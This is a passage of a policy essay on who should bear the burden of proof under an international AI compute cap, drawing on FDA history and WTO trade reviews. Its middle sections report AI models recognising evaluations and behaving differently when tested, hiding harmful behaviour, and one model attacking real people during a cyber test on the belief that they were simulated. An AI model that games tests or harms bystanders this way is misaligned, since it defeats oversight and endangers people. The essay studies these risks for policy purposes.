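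Most of that loss comes from drugs that never appeared, which nobody can count directly. American companies introduced 233 new chemical compounds as drugs between 1957 and 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and blamed the amendments for the whole shortfall. Grabowski and colleagues objected that other causes could explain part of it. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and advances in toxicology would have made testing more expensive under any law. They still thought the decline was real, since most academic lists of important new drugs also got shorter.

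The FDA at first denied that there was a problem. One official told senators that the public was not missing any significant drug whose safety and effectiveness had been adequately shown. Seidman pointed out that this was nearly a tautology, because the FDA decided what counted as adequately shown. The pharmacologist William Wardell then compared the United States with Britain drug by drug, and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the earlier statements. The agency needed a comparison with another country to see its own needless restrictions, and a worldwide AI cap would leave no other country to compare with.

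Regulators also have personal reasons to prefer rejecting a good drug to approving a bad one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had held too many hearings on the approval of bad drugs to count, but that the agency could not find a single hearing on its failure to approve a good drug. People injured by a drug can testify, but those who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner usually can't be identified. Members of an AI review panel would probably feel the same pressure, whatever standard the treaty gave them.

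Delay can be very expensive even when a regulator hurries. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, credited the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines with unprecedented net benefits, but still put the cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone. Mulligan also counted the harm, which analysts often leave out, of people turning to untested remedies beyond the FDA's reach while they wait for approval. A developer that moved its work to a country outside the treaty would be doing something similar.

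None of these estimates gives the right standard of proof. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to calculate it for each disease in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). Using data on how much death and disability each disease causes, they compared the harm from approving an ineffective drug, which they assumed to have side effects, with the harm from rejecting one that works. They then looked for the trial design that minimized the total expected harm, including harm to the patients in the trial. The table gives their best false-positive rates (the chance that an ineffective drug passes) for two cancers. Its figures for two other diseases come from an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015).

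| Disease | Best false-positive rate | Usual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% | 2.5% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% | 2.5% |

For someone with advanced pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug is much worse than taking a useless one, so the best test is about ten times as lenient as the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual test is too lenient. Montazerhodjat and Lo noted that medicine took the customary 2.5 percent threshold from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

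These percentages are the chance that an ineffective drug is approved, which differs from the chance that an approved drug is ineffective. If half of all candidates were ineffective and trials passed 80 percent of the effective ones, about 3 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective at the usual rate, and about 26 percent at a rate of 27.8 percent.

Their method weighs errors in the same way as the calculation that produced the threshold q*, and it supports a standard that changes with the stakes. Bostrom's calculation in effect treats everyone alive as a patient with a fatal disease, which is why it tolerates such a high risk. But a cancer patient who takes a doubtful drug bears both the risk and the possible benefit. A government that accepted a doubtful AI system to save its own sick would expose healthy people in other countries to a risk they had not agreed to.

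### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has argued that AI companies should have to demonstrate safety before release, as drug companies do. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends that regulators complete some preparatory work first. In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell took approval regulation to mean licensing based on the results of required experiments. They warned that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and its possible harms are very uncertain, but they thought better testing methods could help.

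The first argument for copying drug law is that users depend on manufacturers for information. Patients can't judge a drug, doctors rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them, and manufacturers have little reason to be candid. People who use an AI model know even less about how its developer trained it. Putting the burden on the applicant also gives companies a reason to produce evidence they would not otherwise pay for. One manufacturer submitted a 27-page application in 1938 and another of about 72,000 pages thirty years later. Much of the later application was paperwork, but by then controlled experiments had replaced the doctors' testimonials the FDA once relied on. A developer that could not sell a model without good safety evidence would probably invest much more in learning how to produce it.

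The comparison is weakest on containing harm during early testing, which is where it matters most for a cap. A phase 1 trial may harm the volunteers, but it is safe for society because the harm stops with the people who take the drug. They have also consented, as the rules have required since the 1960s. Drugs have sometimes put other people at risk. Thalidomide injured children who had not consented, and the FDA worried that Makena might raise the cancer risk of children exposed to it before birth. But these risks fell on the patients' own families. A model that escaped from its developer during a test could hurt people anywhere, so the parties would need to know that the first stage was reasonably safe before they had the evidence it was meant to produce.

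A drug trial also depends on comparison. The placebo group showed that the women taking Makena would have done just as well without it. There is only one civilization, so no experiment can compare a world that has superintelligence with one that doesn't. Researchers can still run controlled tests of narrower failures, for instance by counting how often a model tries to leave its test environment, but those counts are much less useful for rare failures than for common ones. If 3,000 independent trials produce no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which is far too high for a disaster that would end civilization.

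AI models also change faster than drugs. The second Makena trial took nine years, and the injection did not change in that time. Developers replace AI models within months, and they can alter an approved one by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new application. If every update required one, approvals would arrive after the products were obsolete, but without any such requirement, a developer could win approval for a harmless version and then change it. A compute cap avoids some of this problem because it limits the training run and doesn't require a judgment about the product, but the panel that reviews the cap still has to generalize from existing models to future ones.

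A pill also has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, although trials conceal who is getting the placebo because patients and doctors behave differently when they know. An AI system, unlike a pill, may behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested, and researchers have evidence that models can do this. Requiring a second trial would then help much less than the 1-in-1,600 figure implies, because a model that can recognize one test may well recognize the next.

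Even a perfect test would not settle who enforces the result. The FDA judges companies under US law and does not sell medicines that compete with theirs. A company that disagrees can go to court but can't exempt itself from the decision. Once the FDA had ruled on Makena, nobody could lawfully ship it between states. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would judge a request from a country that is trying to catch up with them. If they refused, the applicant could give notice and leave the treaty. If they approved and later changed their minds, they would have to persuade a sovereign government to give up models it had already trained.

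## What evidence of safety can exist while development is restricted

Drug law exempts testing from its ban on unapproved drugs, but in the running case the third state may not train even one 10^25 model to see how it behaves. Critics therefore argue that putting the burden of proof on those who want to relax the restrictions amounts to a permanent ban.

### The objection that nobody can prove safety

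One argument starts from an agreement that limits AI development until somebody proves that more powerful systems are safe. Many researchers worry most about a system that hides its aims even from people who examine it closely. Such a system would behave as well in tests as a safe one, so examiners couldn't use good behavior to distinguish them. Without a breakthrough in reading a model's internal workings, nobody could prove safety within months, and perhaps not within decades. Meanwhile, chips keep improving, so the longer the limit lasts, the larger the jump in capability when it ends. That gives governments another reason to keep the limit, and states that all wanted a pause could end up with a ban.

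In another version of the objection, regulators would find some reading of the rule that developers could satisfy. But nobody yet knows which kinds of advanced AI are safe, so regulators would have to ask for something other than proof of safety. They might demand thousands of pages of documents, which only large companies could afford to write, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never uses a racial slur. A dangerous model could meet either requirement.

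Supporters of the burden answer that "safe enough" can mean a chance of danger below an agreed threshold, such as the 1 percent used earlier, rather than certainty. AI companies already argue in these terms. In 2025 Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models at "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

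This answers the demand for certainty but not the worry about deception. If a deceptive system and a safe one produce the same results, a panel that starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance of danger will still believe that after reading them, and the cap will stay. Iraq had a similar problem when UN inspectors expected it to show that it had no banned weapons. The cap can end only if some kind of evidence distinguishes the two systems and someone can gather it while the cap lasts.

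### Safety cases

A safety case organizes evidence that somebody already has. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The evidence might be a set of attacks that the model attempted and failed. The argument explains why those failures show that the model lacks the ability. A large case splits its main claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence, so an objector can point to the exact step that fails.

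The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build a system to a specification and can list most of its hazards in advance. AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and Lee and colleagues note that its behavior can change qualitatively with scale. The third state would have to write its case about a model that doesn't exist, and the cap prevents it from checking any argument that its 10^24 results carry over to that model.

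A trend would be better evidence than a single result. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that alignment is probably hard if developers keep struggling to stop models from deceiving people or gaming their rewards, but may be easier if they find remedies that work reliably as models get bigger. The third state could train models at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and show that its remedies worked at every size. It would then be reasonable to expect them to work at the next size up, unless the ability to deceive testers first appears in that larger model.

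A safety case can fail even when reviewers accept its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, but the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

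If those seeking to relax restrictions had to meet a high standard of proof, Anthropic's original document would not have met it. Anthropic could also never have obtained some of the later evidence, because it came from months of public use of a model that the law would have forbidden anyone to train.

### Tests that models can recognize

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, and alignment evaluations test whether it would. A capability test can be convincing if the model fails even when skilled testers try hard to get it to succeed. But states want a higher cap because they want more capable models, and each time the cap rises, it gets harder to defend the claim that a model can't do something dangerous.

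According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the companies had first needed to prove that the models could not provide such help, the same test results would have blocked the releases.

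Tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues warn that this ability has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

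How much this weakens the evidence depends on how the model behaves when it suspects a test. In the worst case, an unsafe model would behave well whenever it suspected one. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of 3,000 trials, only about 120 trials would show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Even if it behaved well in all 120, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 40, rather than the earlier figure of 1 in 1,000.

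Some evidence points toward that worst case. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they added awareness. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognized a test, so the problem may get harder to detect as it gets worse.

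Nobody has measured well how much recognizing a test changes the newest models' safety results. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much. A review panel would need that estimate to decide how far to discount a passed test.

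Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such a failure as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nothing was real.

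Researchers could get around the problem if they could read a model's intentions directly from its internal activity. People who raise the impossibility objection say this breakthrough is missing, and it still is. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it now concentrates on safety uses that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. The team does not consider its tools reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The need for reliable tools is growing because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or another AI to check.

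A compute cap permits all these tests on models below it, but those models may be too weak to be worth testing. The models behind the 2026 findings almost certainly took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. An agreement that banned new models of this kind and also took the existing ones away from researchers would remove the best available subjects for studying deception. Negotiators could let approved laboratories keep the existing models under guard for research.

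### Mathematical guarantees

A proof would avoid the problem of deception, because a theorem holds whether or not a system is trying to deceive its examiners. Engineers in aviation and rail already use formal proofs in safety cases to show that a system meets its specification. But nobody has written a specification for "does not try to take power", and better theorem-proving doesn't help without one. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text toward a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and never write down everything it should and shouldn't do.

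Researchers can prove narrower claims, for example that small changes to an image will not change a small network's answer, or that the software around a model sends messages out by only one route. Proving the second would help a safety case a good deal, though the proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that the model can't persuade an employee to let it out.

A compute cap hardly interferes with work on safety proofs, since a mathematician can prove a theorem about containment without a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. An agreement that also restricted research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft does, might unintentionally restrict some of this work. Proofs currently cover very little of what a review panel needs to know, so if the panel took "provable" literally in Aguirre's "provable safety guarantees", the cap would stay in place for a long time.

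### Expert consensus

Experts can help diplomats who can't judge the technical evidence themselves, but an expert consensus is only as reliable as the results it is based on. The closest thing to an international consensus is the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues. More than 100 experts guided it, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Its list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. It makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or government.

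This group has no mandate to declare a higher cap safe, so a panel that waited for it to do so could wait forever. Its members also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They wrote this about imposing restrictions, but states deciding when to lift them would have the same problem, since conclusive evidence of safety would also arrive late.

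Experts disagree about the question that matters most for the cap, which is how hard it is to align powerful AI. Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus and quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. A restriction could prolong this disagreement, because experts change their minds mainly when they see new results. If the ban prevents the relevant experiments, a poll in year six may mostly record what people already thought in year one. It would be more useful to ask experts, before the cap takes effect, which results would change their minds.

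### A record without incidents

People trust aircraft largely because so many flights have ended safely. A clean record under an AI cap builds up much more slowly. Suppose the panel starts by estimating a 10 percent chance that models at the cap are unsafe, and that unsafe models would have a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident each year. Six years without an incident would lower the panel's estimate only to about 5.6 percent, and it would take about 23 years to get below 1 percent.

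Even 23 years without an incident would be weak evidence about the safety of a larger model. Supporters of the cap would say that it had worked, and opponents would say that the danger had never been real. The record could distinguish between these explanations only if some models above the cap had been in use during the same years.

### Licensed research and its risk

The usual proposal for gathering evidence of safety under these restrictions is licensed research, in which one or a few supervised projects may train above the cap while the ban holds for everyone else.

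Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for supervised development, a government-run project to build human-level AI would stop at set checkpoints and continue only after its staff had made a safety case for the next stage. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse a new training run. A separate team that had no part in managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

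The checkpoints must be close together, because each one provides evidence only about the next small step. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework in 2025 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, had doubled. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. The tenfold increase requested by the third state is larger than any of these. A licensed project that stopped at every doubling could reach 10^25 in four steps, and the board could end it after any of them.

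But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a catastrophe could begin during training or internal use, if somebody stole the model or it escaped. Even an institute devoted to safety can lose control of an experiment, as AISI did in July. It had given AI agents internet access to make its cyber test realistic, and in a few runs they used that access against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, after it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests. Those repairs are sensible, but a licensed project might not be able to make them after a failure.

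A license also benefits whoever holds it. If the United States and China ran the only project, they would learn how to build the larger model while everyone else waited. If the third state ran it, that state would get much of what it had asked for before the panel had ruled. A joint project would be fairer, but it would give more governments a chance to copy the model. The agreement should specify in advance which results would raise the cap. Otherwise the parties would accept the risk of the experiment and then argue about whether its results justified raising the cap.

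### Who holds the evidence

Frontier laboratories hold most of the existing evidence and employ many of the people who can interpret it. A state without such a laboratory can't produce similar evidence and often can't check what it receives. This makes it harder for a latecomer to win a higher cap if the burden of proof falls on those who want to relax restrictions, and harder for a cautious state to show that other countries' models are dangerous if the burden falls on those who want to keep the restrictions.

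Even a government with a strong testing institute may need a company's consent to test its models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI tested the next version before its release.

Two companies have since begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six team members work with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can require it to redact sensitive information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded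 assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These limits can remove most of what an outsider would want to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier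 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

Much of the redacted evidence in the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A foreign government might accept a trusted evaluator's summary of a clear result. If the result were ambiguous, the government would have to rely on the evaluator's judgment because it could not see enough to form its own. Under a treaty, there would be even more reason to redact, because other people may learn how to use a training method from the evidence that it is safe. A party could also use these legitimate reasons as an excuse to hide evidence.

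*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the access began that METR could not be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. An accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism about authority is the strongest, and a treaty could address it by giving evaluators a legal right of entry that no company could cancel. The treaty could also let states without an AI laboratory nominate some evaluators. Training enough qualified people would take longer.

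According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful to the third state and to others outside the leading laboratories. A government that isn't allowed to read a company's training logs could still send staff to a secure site, run the published test on the same model and see whether it gets the same result.

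## Making those who keep restrictions justify them at intervals

The third state may be unable to prove safety while the cap lasts, so negotiators could make the cap's supporters prove danger instead. Under this burden on continuation, the restriction expires on a fixed date unless its supporters first answer a set question and support their answer with adequate evidence. In the running case, the ban on training between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP might end after year six unless its supporters showed that such training was still too dangerous, and the third state would not have to file anything.

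Trade law has used rules of this kind since the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995. Its members must review provisional health restrictions within a "reasonable" time and must end anti-dumping duties after five years unless they can justify keeping them.

### Provisional restrictions without a fixed date

Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a state may not keep a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence. As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a state act provisionally on the pertinent information available when the evidence is insufficient, but the state must seek the information necessary for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the restriction within a reasonable period. A state that breaks any of these conditions loses the exception, and it cannot appeal to the precautionary principle to avoid them.

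Japan lost its claim to the exception in 1999, in *Japan – Agricultural Products II*. It had required fruit exporters to test their pest treatment separately on each variety, in case the treatment worked less well on some. The United States complained, and Japan replied that its rule was provisional. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled against Japan because it had not met the duties that apply after a provisional rule is adopted. It therefore didn't have to decide whether the evidence had been insufficient at the start. The information Japan had collected didn't address whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. Japan had also failed to review the rule in about four years, although the missing research would have been relatively easy.

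The Appellate Body required a state to look for information relevant to the risk, but did not require the research to succeed. It declined to set one number of years for everyone. A reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to get and on the nature of the restriction.

Ducom, one of the experts advising the tribunal, thought neither side had done the necessary research. Japan had little data to support its demand for separate tests, but the American claim that one treatment would work on every variety, including future ones, was also an extrapolation. The missing research hurt each side on the point it had to prove. Japan lost its exception because it had not looked for the evidence. The United States failed to show that the lighter rule of testing each kind of fruit once would protect Japan equally well.

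States that kept an AI cap under a rule like Article 5.7 would have to research the question in dispute. If the dispute was about whether some danger first appears between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a thousand tests of models at 10^24 FLOP would not satisfy the rule.

The rule's weakness is that nobody decides whether a reasonable period has passed until somebody sues. American authorities took almost 12 years to complete their review of Argentina's request to reopen the US market to its animals and meat, and the restriction stayed in place throughout (Ishikawa, 2017, *United States—Measures Affecting the Importation of Animals*).

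### Beef hormones and the retaliation that followed

In the dispute over hormone-treated beef, both sides kept restrictions for years without an expiry date. The European Union banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The WTO ruled against the ban in 1998 because no proper risk assessment supported it. The EU kept the ban, and the United States and Canada won permission to impose retaliatory duties on European goods.

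In 2003 the EU passed a new directive that made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. The US Trade Representative argued in a statement to the Appellate Body (*United States*, 2008) that the EU had only relabelled the same ban. If an AI agreement required less justification for provisional restrictions than for permanent ones, its members could likewise relabel permanent restrictions as provisional.

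The EU said that the new directive complied with the ruling and that the reason for retaliation had therefore ended. It asked for consultations in November 2004, and the case reached the Appellate Body in 2008. Under WTO rules, retaliation may last only until the other state removes the illegal measure, but the retaliating state does not have to justify the retaliation again while it continues.

The EU lost on this point. According to InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008), the Appellate Body held that the EU had not established a violation, because it had not been shown that the illegal measure was gone. It also overturned a lower panel's finding that the continued sanctions were illegal. The EU told the WTO (2008) that it was disappointed and had found the panel's reasoning convincing. The retaliation had begun as a temporary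 measure, but because it had no expiry date, the state suffering it had, in effect, to prove that the reason for it had ended.

The EU did better on Article 5.7. The panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before accepting that science once good enough to assess a risk had become insufficient. The Appellate Body rejected that test as too strict. The EU read this to mean that tribunals should not ignore genuine uncertainty, especially when new evidence casts doubt on earlier risk assessments. Supporters of an AI cap could argue similarly. If researchers discover in year five that models recognize a test everybody trusted in year two, the evidence of safety is weaker even though the results are unchanged.

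The United States and the EU settled the dispute in 2009 with a larger EU import quota for hormone-free beef. The WTO never decided whether the five provisional bans had outlasted a reasonable period.

### Duties that expire after five years

A company dumps a product when it sells the product abroad for less than it charges at home, or for less than the product costs to make. If dumping injures producers in the importing country, that country's government may add a duty to the price.

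Until 1995, the United States put the burden of proof on those who wanted an anti-dumping order lifted. An order ended only if the Department of Commerce found no dumping in three consecutive annual reviews, and a price gap of 0.5 percent was enough to keep an exporter under the order. Thirty-one orders from the 1970s were still in force in 1994 (Moore, 2004, *Can the US Dump Antidumping?*). WTO members then agreed to end each duty within five years unless their authorities found that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without it.

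*Sunset Reviews*, a guide by the US International Trade Commission, explains that under American law the Department of Commerce decides whether dumping is likely, and the Commission, an independent agency, decides whether injury is likely. The order stays in force only if both agencies answer yes.

Failing to respond to a review has different consequences for domestic producers and foreign exporters. If no domestic producer tells Commerce within 15 days that it wants to take part, Commerce revokes the order without further review, as PolicyRisk's *Commerce checks if China steel rods still need tariffs* explains. If the foreign exporters don't respond, Commerce assumes that dumping will continue or resume, and the Commission bases its decision only on the domestic industry's evidence.

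The table shows what happened to duties that reached their expiry date. The American figures are Moore's. The European figures combine the reviews in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) with automatic expiries. The data on automatic expiries come from EU Monitor for 2023 and from the European Commission's *43rd Annual Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) for 2024.

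| Duties | Lapsed because nobody asked to keep them | Ended after a review | Kept after a review | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, all orders reviewed 1998–2002 | 75 | 59 | 172 | 56% |
| US, only orders imposed between 1990 and mid-1997 | 16 | 12 | 90 | 76% |
| EU, 2023–2024 | 4 | 1 | 34 | 87% |

Domestic industries that asked for renewal usually got it. American authorities kept 74 percent of the contested orders in Moore's full sample, and 30 of the 32 issued after the 1995 reform. The EU confirmed 74 duties and ended two in its expiry reviews from 2020 to 2024.

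Some duties have stayed in place through several reviews. The EU began investigating Chinese tungsten carbide in December 1988 and renewed its duty in 2017 and again in 2023, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *European Union* (2026). In November 2026 the USITC (2026) kept American duties on steel nails from five countries.

### Does review become routine renewal?

These figures support the objection that those who want to keep a restriction soon learn to pass its reviews, so an expiry date rarely ends it. But a high renewal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Producers may ask for renewal mainly when they have a good case, and some of the duties may still be needed. A better sign that reviews have become routine is that reviewers' decisions don't depend on the evidence.

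The Department of Commerce found that dumping was likely in all 231 contested cases covered by Moore's *Department of Commerce Administration of Antidumping Sunset Reviews* (2002), which called the department's approach mechanistic. The Cato Institute followed the reviews until May 2005 and counted the same finding in 255 out of 255 cases.

A case about steel pipes for oil wells shows how this can happen. In 1995 the United States put a duty of only 1.36 percent on pipes from Argentina, and Siderca, the only Argentine exporter that had taken part in the investigation, stopped selling there (Grossman and Wauters, 2008, *United States – Sunset Reviews of Antidumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods from Argentina*). The largest Mexican producer also left the market, so the annual reviews found no dumping by it.

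When an exporter stops selling to the United States after a duty is imposed, Commerce treats this as a sign that the company can't sell there without dumping. Continued dumping is also a reason to renew the duty. To get the duty lifted, a company would have to keep selling in quantity at fair prices while paying it. The duty removes most of the evidence about what would happen without it, and Commerce treats that lack of evidence as a reason to keep the duty. Reviewers of an AI cap could likewise count both a clean safety record and any incident as reasons to renew it.

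Bown and Wauters (2008), who studied the Mexican case, think WTO tribunals debate the wrong questions when they judge these reviews. A forward-looking review should examine why exporters dumped and why the domestic industry was vulnerable. A similar review for AI would identify what made larger training runs dangerous when states adopted the cap, then check whether it still does.

The Commission was less predictable than Commerce. It ended 59 of the same 231 orders, so reviews with the same parties and the same deadline can end differently depending on who decides and what they must find. Because the two agencies answer different questions, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the Commission's independence.

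Moore's statistical analysis found that orders were much more likely to survive if foreign companies stayed out of the Commission's review. Taking part in the Commerce review made no measurable difference, and in about 90 percent of cases the companies didn't take part. Among orders that predated the 1995 reform, the Commission ended 51 of the 145 it reviewed in full and only six of the rest. Companies probably pay for lawyers when they expect to win, which may explain some of this pattern.

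The Commission was also more willing to end the oldest orders, which came up for review first. The ten contested Japanese orders it revoked all dated from before 1990. Nearly all orders imposed after 1990 survived, so Moore could find almost nothing that predicted the outcome of their reviews. Chinese exporters won only two of 36 contested reviews.

Adding a question about costs to the review may not help much. EU law forbids an import duty that is against the EU's overall economic interest, including the interests of the companies and consumers who buy the product. The EU still renewed 74 of 76 duties. The test's wording may be part of the reason, since a duty fails only if someone shows that it does more harm than good.

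Even so, the 1995 reform had an effect. In *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews*, de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur compared revocations around the world from 1979 to 2005 and estimated that the likelihood of a duty being revoked at five years rose from 0–2 percent to 45 percent. They describe the reach of the WTO's rules as "uneven" in their subtitle, which fits the American record.

Much of the benefit in the United States came from the 15-day notice, since more orders lapsed because nobody asked to keep them than because their supporters lost. A similar notice would do little for the main limit in an AI agreement, because at least one incumbent would surely ask to keep it. It could be useful for the many lesser rules in a treaty, such as reporting duties for small training runs or bans on particular lines of research. Some of these would become pointless within a few years and could lapse without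 anyone having to prove that they were.

### How long the interval should be

The MIRI draft is based on an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. If that is right, a model trained at the computation cap at the end of a five-year term would match one that needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Evidence from the last review would then be about much weaker systems than the ones in use.

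The developers' own safety frameworks suggest a shorter interval. In 2025, they called for new evaluations once effective compute had grown by a set factor. With training compute held at the cap and algorithms improving at that pace, this growth would take about 8 months under OpenAI's framework, 15 under Anthropic's and 20 under Google DeepMind's. If the treaty's limits on algorithm research held progress to 1.5-fold a year, Anthropic's interval would stretch to almost three and a half years, so the right interval depends on how well the rest of the agreement works.

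Short intervals also have problems. One is that a yearly review could still be unfinished when the next is due. The EU renewed its duty on tungsten carbide for five years from June 2017, but the next renewal took effect only in August 2023, 14 months after that term ended.

WTO rules let a duty remain in force while a review is pending. Negotiators would have to decide whether an AI cap would too. If so, its supporters would gain from a slow review; otherwise, its opponents could end the cap by delaying the review. Letting the cap continue for at most six months past its expiry date would limit both tactics. The voting rule also matters, as it does when governments renew sanctions.

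Frequent expiry dates also affect what companies do between reviews. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend the time beforehand preparing to expand, and that the parties might have to restrict such preparation too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Everyone who wants to influence the decision could also organize around the expiry date. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center. A developer would therefore always be within one construction period of a possible lapse if the agreement expired every year, but only in the last year of the five-year term that Finke recommends.

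More frequent reviews also create more chances to end the cap by mistake. Suppose the cap remains necessary for ten years and each review has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly letting it lapse. The chance of at least one wrongful lapse is about 40 percent with ten annual reviews and 10 percent with two five-year reviews. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a panel that sees much the same evidence every year will probably reach the same answer. But less frequent reviews leave an unnecessary cap in place longer. If the cap becomes unnecessary at a random time, it lasts half an interval too long on average, which is six months with annual reviews and two and a half years with five-year reviews.

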